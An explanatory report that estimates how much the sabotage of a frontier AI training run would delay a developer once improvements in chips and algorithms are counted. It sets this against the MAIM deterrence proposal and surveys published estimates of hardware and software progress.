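# How much sabotage of an AI training run delays a rival when chips and algorithms keep improving

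## Downtime, lost work and later arrival

Sabotage of an AI training run is the deliberate destruction or corruption of the computation that produces an AI model. The developer loses computing time and reaches the capability it was working towards later than it otherwise would have. This delay can be quite different in length from the computing time lost, because chips and training methods keep improving while the developer recovers, and a second attempt can use the improvements. The length of the delay became a practical question in 2025, when three American authors proposed that states deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

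### Training runs, clusters and checkpoints

A large language model, the AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mostly of weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that store what the model has learned. A training run is the computation that produces them. The software predicts pieces of text, measures how wrong the predictions were, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats. Engineers call each round a step. The arithmetic runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once, and developers wire thousands of them into a cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta on a cluster so large that it spans several data-center buildings. A normal step there takes about 20 seconds.

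In most such clusters the chips work in lockstep, so one faulty chip stops the whole run. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Developers cope by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which training can resume. A checkpoint has to hold more than the model's weights. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of large training runs, also lists the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the seeds of the random number generators.

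A developer with a recent checkpoint loses little work in an accident. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 GPUs, found that 23 abnormal stops lost an average of just under an hour of work each. Developers can also store copies in several places. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps small, frequent checkpoints in the memory of the training machines and their neighbors, and sends full ones to remote storage in case the entire cluster goes down. A developer would lose months of work only if all of those copies were missing, damaged or untrustworthy. The example below makes that strong assumption, mostly to keep the arithmetic simple.

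### Compute and effective compute

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The total is the product of the number of chips, each chip's top speed in operations per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use a top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for one common Nvidia chip and assume that training reaches 15% to 35% of it in the main stage. At 30% of top speed, 10,000 of these chips perform nearly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months.

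Software progress is the fall over time in the compute needed for a given capability, as algorithms, data and training techniques improve. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and software by multiplying training compute by the efficiency of the algorithms and data, relative to a reference year. If methods become twice as efficient, the same 10,000 chips still perform nearly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in six months, but the effective compute doubles to nearly 10²⁶, and the developer gets a model that would have taken 20,000 chips with the old methods.

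The single multiplier is a simplification. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, cautions in a newsletter post setting out these definitions that some innovations help large runs much more than small ones. An innovation that doubles efficiency at one scale of training may therefore not do so at another.

### A run that starts in January

Suppose a developer begins a six-month training run on 1 January. An attack destroys the run on 1 May, after four months, and leaves no usable checkpoint. The developer needs two months to get its cluster working again and restarts the run from the beginning on 1 July.

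| Date | No attack | Attack, then the same chips and methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Run starts | Run starts |
| 1 May | Four months of work complete | Attack destroys the run |
| 1 July | Run finishes | Training restarts from nothing |
| 1 November | | Four months of work complete again |
| 1 January, next year | | Run finishes |

Six months is long for a training run but realistic. Epoch AI reports that training times for leading language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense.

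Nominal downtime is how long the attack keeps the developer from training, which here is two months, May and June. Project setback is downtime plus the time needed to redo the lost work with the original chips and methods, which here is two months plus four, or six months. In the table, this setback is both the gap between the two finishing dates and the time from the attack on 1 May to 1 November, when the developer has regained its lost progress.

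Engineers already split ordinary failures in a similar way. In *PHOENIX*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) mark four moments on a timeline: the last state from which the run can recover, the failure, the resumption of training, and the point where the run has caught up. They count the time to restart separately from the time spent repeating work. The repeated work averages about half the interval between checkpoints, or roughly 17 minutes per failure with Meta's step time and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The delay from an ordinary failure equals the setback because chips and algorithms don't improve noticeably in 17 minutes, but this isn't true of a six-month setback, which gives them time to improve.

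Effective delay is how much later the developer reaches a stated capability than it would have without the attack, given the chips and methods it can actually use for the second run. In the January example, the restart begins on the day the undisturbed run would have finished, so the effective delay equals the length of the second run. If nothing has improved, that is six months. If by July the developer has better chips or needs less computation for the same result, the delay is shorter. How much shorter depends on where the improvements come from and whether the attack slowed them too.

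Some improvement is exogenous, meaning that it continues even if the attacked project stops. Examples are a chipmaker's next product and an algorithm that another laboratory publishes. Other improvement is endogenous, meaning that it depends on the attacked project's own compute, staff and models. If the attack idles the machines that the developer's researchers use to test ideas, endogenous progress slows along with the training run.

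The delay also depends on whether the developer is leading or following. Frontier progress is software progress by whoever is reaching a capability for the first time. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that someone has already reached, and a follower has help that a leader lacks. Denain and Wu list publications and rumors, training on a leading model's outputs, working backwards from its behavior, and simply knowing that the capability is possible. If a competitor reaches the capability in August, an attacked leader becomes a follower, and its second run may need less compute than its first.

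### What counts as arriving

The effective delay is the time between when the developer would have reached a given point without the attack and when it actually reaches it. The first date can't be observed, only estimated. In the example it is assumed to be 1 July, but a real run might have slipped for ordinary reasons even without an attack. Each month of error in that date adds a month of error to the delay.

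The end of a training run is also a poor guide to when a developer gains a capability. Developers usually pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for doing tasks well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, the standard measure of how well the pretrained model predicts text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, was writing about limits on AI development, but the point also applies to sabotage. A developer that finishes pretraining on 1 July may still be weeks or months from the ability it wanted, and an attack on pretraining does not determine how long the later stage will take.

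An estimate of the delay therefore has to state which capability is delayed, and the estimate changes with that choice. One option is to choose a named model. Denain and Wu describe the final training run as "the one that produces the model with a name", and that model's release date is easy to observe. But the date can mislead, because after an attack the developer may drop the old design and train a better one. The named model would then never be released, but its abilities would still arrive, perhaps only a few months late.

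A score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, avoids that problem because any model can reach it. But the measured delay can depend on which score is chosen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives two figures for each model, the task length at which it should succeed half the time and the length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. A developer aiming for eight-hour tasks will normally reach 50% success before 80%, and an attack may delay the two dates by different amounts.

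The same attack can also cause different effective delays in different subjects. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* recorded in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. If the restarted run used new data that was mostly mathematical, the developer could recover its mathematics score faster than its programming score.

The thresholds that worry governments are broader and harder to date. The usual example is automated AI research, where AI systems design their successors. Anthropic tracks the share of its AI research and development that AI performs, one of the measures proposed in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That share can rise for years without research becoming automated on any particular day, so somebody has to choose a percentage that counts as automated before a delay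 can be measured. Even close access doesn't settle the date. Evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) saw internal evidence that Anthropic would not let them publish, but much of it had several plausible readings, and a foreign intelligence service would probably see less.

With a broad threshold, the date also depends on more than the lost run. Denain and Wu found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing spending at the three developers they examined. Losing the model could hold up everything else if researchers were waiting for it to help with their work, but the date of automated research might hardly move if they could continue without it.

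### The proposal behind the question

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They defined superintelligence as AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argued that a state with sole control of such a system could dominate every other state, and that a state which built one and lost control of it would endanger everyone, so rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The comparison is loose, because under MAIM states threaten to disrupt a project before it succeeds, whereas in nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. The clearest trigger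 they offer is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. Responses would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, and then to physical strikes and wider hostilities. They want states to tell each other which actions would provoke a response and eventually to accept inspection, so that fear of sabotage restrains everyone and few attacks take place.

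All this requires sabotage, or the fear of it, to delay a project for long enough. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that MAIM should forestall destabilizing projects "for some years", until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They also expect a recursion to take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to notice and act, and they believe powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

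None of those periods is the effective delay from a destroyed training run. In the January example, the full setback is six months, before allowing for better chips or methods. For the delay to reach "some years", the threat alone would have to deter the developer from trying, the attacker would have to strike repeatedly, or the damage would have to extend to the chips and the factories that make them.

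Critics challenged this part of the plan early. *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably slow a project without stopping it, because developers can restart a spoiled run or go back to the last good version. The essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors an international halt to advanced AI development. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that developers can rebuild destroyed data centers and move training elsewhere. Whether a delay would be enough to deter anyone is a separate dispute. Neither essay estimates how much later a developer would arrive after losing one run.

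## Why a restarted run takes less time

In the January example, the attacked developer restarts on 1 July with all of the training still to do, but with six more months of progress in chips and methods. Three quantities are enough for a first estimate of how much this helps: L₀, how long the original run would have taken; r, the time from the start of the original run to the restart; and g, the growth rate of the effective compute (useful training) that a fixed budget buys. The derivation below is original to this report, but it builds on a framework that Epoch AI published in 2022 for working out how long a training run should last.

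### From setback to delay

Suppose that progress compounds smoothly, so that g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If a dollar buys four times as much useful training after a year, g is ln 4, or about 1.39 per year. After a time r, the same budget lets the developer train exp(gr) times as fast as on the original start date, where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The second run therefore lasts

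L₀ · exp(−gr)

Counting from the original start, the developer would have finished at L₀ without the attack. With the attack it finishes at r + L₀ · exp(−gr). The effective delay, D, is the difference between the two:

D = r − L₀ · (1 − exp(−gr))

When an attack leaves nothing to resume from, r equals the project setback, because the lost work and the downtime add up to the time between the two starts. The term after the minus sign is the time the developer recovers through progress.

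Epoch AI uses growth rates of 3× a year for software progress and 1.35× a year for hardware price-performance, the amount of computing that a dollar buys. Multiplying them gives 4.05× a year, so g is about 1.40. Effective compute therefore roughly doubles over the six months from January to July. The second run takes about 3.0 months and ends around the end of September, so the six-month setback delays the rival by about three months.

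The same six-month run gives quite different results for other restart dates:

| Time from original start to restart | Length of second run | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.3 months | 0.3 months |
| 3 months | 4.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 6 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| 12 months | 1.5 months | 7.5 months |
| 16 months | 0.9 months | 10.9 months |

A short postponement delays the developer by much less than its own length. When r is small, exp(−gr) is close to 1 − gr, so the delay is close to r · (1 − gL₀). For the six-month run, gL₀ is about 0.70, so each month lost at the very beginning delays the developer by only about 0.3 months. Each further month of waiting saves less training time, because the run is already shorter. If repairs in the January example took three months instead of two, the extra month would delay the developer by about 20 days.

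A faster second run offsets only a small part of a very long postponement. However fast progress is, the developer can save at most L₀, the length of the original run. Suppose L₀ is six months and the developer can't restart until 16 months after it first began. Effective compute has grown more than sixfold by then, so the second run takes under a month, but the developer still finishes 10.9 months late. It has saved about five of a possible six months, so almost all of any further waiting will add to the delay.

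The cap also means that shorter runs recover less from the same wait. A developer whose run would have taken three months, and who restarts six months after first starting, arrives 4.5 months late, compared with 3.0 months for the six-month run. (A three-month run also has less work to lose, so a six-month gap would require more downtime.)

The January result depends much more on the software rate than on the hardware rate. Across Epoch AI's range for software progress, 2× to 6× a year, the delay falls from 3.7 months to 2.1. Across its range for price-performance, 1.25× to 1.47×, the delay changes by only about a week. Epoch AI more recently estimated, from the chips purchased in each quarter, that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Using that figure instead of 1.35× shortens the delay from 3.0 months to 2.8.

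### Starting now or waiting

This formula is based on the framework in *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022). The paper models a developer with a fixed budget and deadline who chooses when to start training, aiming to fit in as much compute as possible. Starting later leaves less time to train but lets the developer use better chips.

If price-performance grows at rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T does computation proportional to exp(gS) · (T − S). With time measured in days, starting a day later raises the first factor by a fraction g and cuts the second by a fraction 1/(T − S). These effects cancel when T − S = 1/g, so this is the best length for a run. A developer who plans a longer run will do less computation by the deadline than a competitor who starts later and buys better chips.

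If only hardware improves, at the 0.281 a year that Sevilla and colleagues estimate, the best length for a training run is about 3.6 years. Each additional trend that rewards waiting to start shortens it. Adding software progress, at a rate of 0.541 a year that they took from research on image recognition, brings it down to 1.2 years. Budgets were growing faster than either, at about 1.03 a year, so a developer who waited could also expect to have more to spend. With all three trends, the best length is 6.5 months.

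This last result assumes that a developer has to choose its whole cluster at the start. If it can instead add chips during the run as money comes in, it no longer needs to wait for a larger budget, and the best length with hardware progress and rising budgets goes back to 3.6 years. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues amended the article to cover the case in which software improves as well. Here the developer can keep adding chips but has to keep the training recipe (the algorithms, data and settings) that it chose on the first day, and the best length is 10.2 months. This is shorter than the 1.2 years for hardware and software progress without rising budgets, because the developer also has to use the old recipe on all the chips it adds later, so a growing budget increases the loss from starting with a poor one.

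Epoch AI's later update uses only hardware and software progress, on the grounds that developers can add new chips during a run with some engineering effort. At 3× and 1.35× a year, the limit is 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. This limit is 1/g, with the same g as in the January example, so progress makes up for a fraction of a short delay roughly equal to the run's length divided by the limit. That is about 70% for a six-month run, and it would be nearly all of the delay for a run at the limit.

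Astronomers made much the same argument in the 1990s about waiting for faster computers. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a researcher waits s months before starting a calculation that would take N months on a current machine, the calculation finishes after s + N · 2^(−s/18) months, including the wait. The paper is partly a joke, but the expression has the same form as the finishing time of a restarted training run, except that an attacker imposes the wait.

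Gottbrath and colleagues look for the earliest finish for a job of fixed size, while Sevilla and colleagues look for the largest job that can be done by a fixed deadline. Both find a limit of 1/g, where g is the growth rate of computing power. The limit is about 26 months when computing power doubles every 18. A calculation that would take longer than this on current machines is worth postponing. For example, one that would take 41 months finishes about three months sooner if the researcher waits a year before buying a computer. For a shorter calculation, a later start always means a later finish, so a forced wait always delays a training run that is below the limit.

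Above the limit, the delay formula can give a negative number. Suppose a run would need a full year, with g at 1.40 as before. If an attacker stops it on the first day and the developer restarts a month later, the second run takes 10.7 months, and the developer finishes about ten days earlier than it would have without the attack. If the attacker instead destroys the run halfway through and the developer restarts the same day, the attack does not delay the developer, because effective compute has doubled by then and the second run takes only six months.

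The delay is negative here because the developer started too early. The best plan for that run was to wait about 2.9 months and then train for 8.6, finishing after 11.5 months, and a developer who followed this plan could only lose from an attack. Because a negative delay measures how bad the original schedule was, an estimate for a very long run should compare the attacked developer with one that planned well, unless there is good reason to think the attacked developer would have kept to the bad schedule.

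### Changing the recipe during a run

The three-month estimate assumes that the original run uses January's methods throughout and the second run uses July's. If developers can improve a run while it is under way, the second run's advantage shrinks, because the undisturbed run would also have sped up. In the extreme case, developers apply every improvement in chips and methods to both runs on the day it appears. If the undisturbed run would still have ended on 1 July, the second run takes 3.5 months, and the delay rises from 3.0 months to 3.5.

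OpenAI has tried both approaches on the same task. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Training took ten months, during which the team kept changing the code, the neural network and the version of the game. To avoid restarting, they used a method they called surgery, which converts a partly trained network into one that fits the new setup and plays about equally well. They did this more than twenty times, about once every two weeks.

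OpenAI then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with only the final code, network and game version. Rerun took two months and about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth of the compute used for the original. It won more than 98% of its games against the finished OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it, while the original had leveled off at a lower skill. Surgery had let the team use new ideas without starting over, but it apparently did not capture their full benefit, so for a run like this the truth is probably somewhere between the two assumptions.

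Rerun is also direct evidence that a second attempt can take much less compute than the first. If somebody had erased OpenAI Five after its last day of training, the team could have had a better player about two months after restarting. Software progress of 3× a year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6 between the two starts, but Rerun cut it by a factor of five. Much of the original's compute went on experiments, reversals and adapting to new versions of the game, which Rerun did not have to repeat. A developer who begins with a settled recipe would save less this way. Berner and colleagues point out that they could not have run Rerun first, because it depended on what they had learned from the original. An attacked developer would therefore get a similar saving only if its code and experienced staff survived.

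### Whether newer chips are within reach

Hardware progress may not shorten the second run at all. A developer whose cluster survives the attack has already bought its chips, and they are no faster in July than they were in January. Better price-performance helps only when it buys new ones. With software progress alone, the second run in the January example takes about 3.5 months, and the delay is the same length. A developer that has to replace destroyed chips is more likely to get newer, faster ones, but it also has to pay for them and wait for them.

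Chips also improve in jumps. Sevilla and colleagues judged that this would sometimes shift the best run length by a few months without changing their conclusions much. That is reasonable for a limit of a year or more, but a shift of that size could change the whole estimate of a three-month delay. Suppose a new generation of chips arrives every two years and improves price-performance by 1.35², or about 1.8×, in one step. The delay is 1.9 months if a new generation arrives between January and July and the developer can spend its budget again on the new chips, and 3.5 months if none arrives.

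Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, is one such jump. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026), a Korean news report from December 2026, reports that Nvidia is now shipping more than 1,000 racks of these chips a month, or about 72,000 GPUs if each rack holds the standard 72. A month's shipments would be plenty for the 10,000-chip run in the example, but they are going to large cloud companies and newer AI cloud providers. A developer that suddenly needs a replacement cluster would have to wait behind these buyers or rent from them.

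Rental prices can also rise while chips improve. *The Great GPU Shortage*, an April 2026 post by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that rental prices for Nvidia's older H100 chip had risen 40% after demand for AI services jumped. If a developer had to pay 40% more to rent the same type of chip for its second run, the same budget would cover only about 70% as many chips. Even with six months of software progress, the second run would then take 4.8 months, and the delay would be 4.8 months instead of 3.0.

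The developer may also be able to use more chips the second time. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown by 5× a year since 2020. Longer runs account for about 1.4× of that, which leaves roughly 3.6× a year from more and better chips. If the January developer's cluster grew at this rate and software progress continued, the second run would take about 1.8 months. But the extra chips would otherwise have trained the next model, so some of the delay would move to that model. The developer could also borrow chips from its researchers, which would slow their work.

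Adding chips speeds up a run less than proportionally. In experiments on the early part of training, Berner and colleagues found that processing eight times as much data per step, with more machines to match, made the system reach a given skill level only about 2.5 times as fast. They suspected that the benefit would be larger later in training, when the problem gets harder. The estimate of 1.8 months assumes that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, so it is probably too optimistic.

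### Do developers plan this way?

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, an essay from a 2023 mentorship program between Epoch AI researchers and Harvard students, is the most direct challenge to Epoch AI's framework. It compares the framework with data on 746 past runs, but most records lacked the run's length, and only 95 runs were usable for most of the analysis. The longest run lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. That exceeds only the shortest limit the essay considers, 5.4 months, which accounts for hardware progress, a newer estimate of software progress, and rising budgets.

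The framework did much worse as a description of how developers behave. If developers delayed their runs to get better chips, they should mostly have used recent ones, but the average run used a GPU about two and a half years old, which gave roughly half the computing per dollar that was available. If developers traded length against chip quality, longer runs should have used worse chips than shorter runs from the same year. The essay finds no such pattern in any year except 2016, which had four data points. Longer runs got much more computation per dollar than shorter ones, so most developers could apparently have gained by training for longer. The results were much the same for runs of more than 100 hours and for runs of more than 10²⁰ FLOP.

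The essay also reports that people in the online community of EleutherAI, a group that develops open language models, said hardware and software progress were too hard to predict for researchers to plan their runs around. The essay gives more than 95% confidence that the framework does not describe past decisions, and 85% confidence that it will not describe future ones. It still describes the limits themselves as plausible.

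Sevilla and colleagues anticipated part of this, arguing that nobody needs to optimize deliberately. Many laboratories start runs at different times, and in any quarter the one that releases the largest model will be the one whose run came closest to the best length. A commenter from Epoch AI later conceded more under the essay, writing that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they would lose by releasing late. The commenter still expected a limit of about a year to hold roughly, as long as chips and algorithms keep improving at recent rates.

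The objection weakens the delay formula less than it weakens the framework. The formula assumes that the restarting developer adopts improvements that already exist, which is much easier than scheduling a run around improvements nobody has seen yet. The finding about old chips still matters because it suggests that many developers would restart on whatever hardware they had. That favors the 3.5-month estimate for the January example, which counts software progress alone, over the 3.0-month one. But I'd be careful about applying this evidence to the largest projects, because the January run is about 500,000 times larger than the essay's 10²⁰ FLOP cutoff for big runs, and a developer spending that much has far more reason to care which chips it uses.

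If developers don't optimize, some could also train past the limit without noticing, and a short interruption would then not delay them. If the limit is 8.6 months, the central estimate, the six-month run is well below it. If the limit is 6.1 months, the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the run is almost exactly at the limit, and postponing its start by a month would delay its completion by only about three days.

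## How fast chips and algorithms improve

The delay in the January example depends mostly on its figure for software progress, 3× a year. That figure is old and comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023. More recent estimates go as high as 60×, while one set of experiments suggests little more than 2×. If a developer restarts on the same chips, the delay is four months at the lowest of these rates and just over three weeks at the highest.

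Poor data explain part of the disagreement. To estimate software progress, researchers need each model's release date, its training compute and some measure of its capability. Developers often keep the compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so researchers have all three for few models. The estimates also differ in whether they cover only pretraining or try to cover all of training, and in whether they track the leading models or how much compute a follower needs to match them.

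### Estimates for the leading models

The 3× figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 22,000 over the whole period. Epoch AI's newsletter post on software progress uses updated data and gives a 95% range of 1.5× to 64× a year. The post's author, who also worked on the paper, concedes that the paper makes the clearly false assumption that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. The paper also covers only pretraining.

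Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrive at about 6×. They first put old and new models on one scale, using 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model gets a single number for its capability, C, which they relate to its training compute, F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that shared a training recipe. Only Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families had enough data, with four models each, and k averaged 0.168 across them. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

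This result is very sensitive to k. If extra compute adds little capability, more of the improvement must come from better software. The rate is 4× a year with the k from Llama 2 alone and 20× with the k from Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range is 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, they got 9×.

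Epoch AI's newsletter gives a still higher best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The author reached this figure by judgment, not calculation, and warns that it could change from day to day. The figure is meant to include post-training, the stage after pretraining, which the other estimates mostly miss because developers publish little about it. Post-training now matters a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Yet o3 scored higher on Anthropic's internal capability index, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137.

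A simpler comparison by Epoch AI gives a lower estimate of algorithmic progress, 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a general knowledge benchmark. This is only one comparison, and newer models may have been trained for the benchmark's type of question.

Any long average may also be out of date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Some of that could come from more compute, so it isn't a direct measure of software progress, but the timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If each speed-up came from adopting the same technique,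 as nostalgebraist suspects, a developer that restarts just after adopting it would save far more than the average suggests, and one that adopted it a year earlier would save less.

### Why followers improve faster

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress are for followers, who are matching capabilities that others have already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a series of scores on a composite of ten benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached the score with less training compute than any earlier model. The slope shows how fast the required compute falls. The median across the scores is 16× a year, and an average weighted by the author's confidence in each line is nearly 60×.

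Individual lines gave rates from 2× to 30,000× a year, so the author also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The later model came out seven and a half months after the earlier one and was more capable, with about a tenth of the training compute. That works out to roughly 40× a year. After considering other research, the author estimates an overall rate of 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

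One commenter argued that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which many people think made up for weak methods with enormous amounts of compute. The author reran the analysis without them. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the commenter withdrew the claim. The commenter's other objections hold up better. Developers of later models may have aimed more directly at the benchmarks or trained on leaked test questions. Reasoning models also do more computation when they answer, which offsets some of the compute saved in training. In any case, a method is hard to trust when its results vary this much with small choices.

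The author and the critic ended up fairly close. The author forecast that the training compute needed to match a September 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would fall 20-fold in a year. The critic forecast about 13-fold, but thought this measure would overstate true catch-up progress. Both thought 3-fold was too low for a follower.

Followers should progress faster mainly because they can learn from a model that already exists. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate a stronger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the compute used to train the original. A follower can also have a strong model write or filter its training data. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, so some apparent progress comes from using somebody else's computation. This doesn't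 matter to a follower recovering from an attack, because the teacher is still available.

A leader has no stronger model to distill. Distillation lowers the cost of reaching capabilities that some model already has, but as Epoch AI notes, it does not give access to higher ones. A follower also knows that the goal can be reached, and often roughly how, while a leader may spend months on ideas that fail. The same attack should therefore delay a follower less than a leader. But if the leading developer keeps its best model for internal use, rivals cannot train on its outputs, and their progress may be closer to the rate for leaders.

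The table applies each estimate to the January example with unchanged chips, where the delay equals the length of the second run. The lowest rate comes from experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025).

| Software progress per year | Source | Effective delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | Epoch AI, from the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues | 4.0 months |
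| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.5 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 2.4 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.9 months |
| 16× | MIRI, median for followers | 1.5 months |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average for followers | 0.8 months |

The last two delays are probably too short, because at those rates a six-month run is a bad plan. The best length for a run is 4.3 months at 16× a year and 2.9 months at 60×. A follower that expected 60× should have started in early March and finished at the beginning of June. Compared with that schedule, the attack delays it by 1.7 months instead of 0.8. The same comparison gives a delay of 1.8 months at 16× and 2.0 months at 10×. For a follower that plans well, the delay is a little under two months almost regardless of which catch-up estimate is right.

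### Gains that need a larger run

All of these rates might overstate what a restarted run would save, because some innovations help mainly large runs. If developers discover one while their runs are small and then scale up, its measured benefit grows even though nobody has invented anything new. A developer that repeats a sabotaged run at its original size gets none of that growth.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much of past progress works this way. They first replaced individual components of a small Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, with older versions and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components cut compute by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together, including the saving from the switch to the Transformer itself, gives 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×.

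They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a modest level of performance the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, gives a factor of 352. A second innovation that depends on scale was the correction of a widely used rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data, which contributed another 3.7×. Everything else came to 2.6×. Multiplied together, these make about 3,360× between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1× a year, and the two innovations that depend on scale account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. (Epoch AI's 2.23× is a slightly different calculation from the same research. At 2.1×, the January delay is 4.1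 months.)

Even 2.1× may be too high for a restarted run, because an attacked developer already uses Transformers and balances model size against training data correctly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the old rule for that balance as a single mistake, corrected in 2022, so nobody can gain from fixing it again. If the developer could count only on improvements like those in the remaining 2.6×, spread over the six years after 2017, its methods would improve by less than 1.2× a year. The second run would then take about five and a half months, and progress would recover almost none of the lost time.

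Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured progress depends on the baseline. Adding mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text, to a series of growing Transformers gives progress of about 63% a year when LSTMs are the baseline. With ordinary Transformers as the baseline, the technique gives a constant twofold gain, so measured progress is zero. For an attacked developer, the right baseline is its own recipe from January, but none of the published estimates uses a baseline that recent.

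Their results also suggest that progress comes from a few large changes, with long periods of small refinements between them. Most six-month gaps would then contain no major change, so a typical restarted run would save less than the average rate implies, though an occasional one would save much more.

The five-and-a-half-month figure is uncertain for several reasons. The Transformers in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, or adjustable weights, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions extend to about 100,000 times the compute the researchers used. They did no experiments on training data, which Epoch AI thinks may be the source of most of the recent progress, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply on an online forum, objects that they tested six innovations when the field has produced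 more than 40, and lists many that went into recent Chinese models. The researchers' own total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000× in the earlier paper.

The objection is also weaker for new techniques than for old ones. If someone discovers a technique in April that works only in very large runs, a developer restarting a very large run in July gets the full benefit. Dependence on scale makes a measured gain misleading only when the gain includes growth in compute that the restarted run doesn't have.

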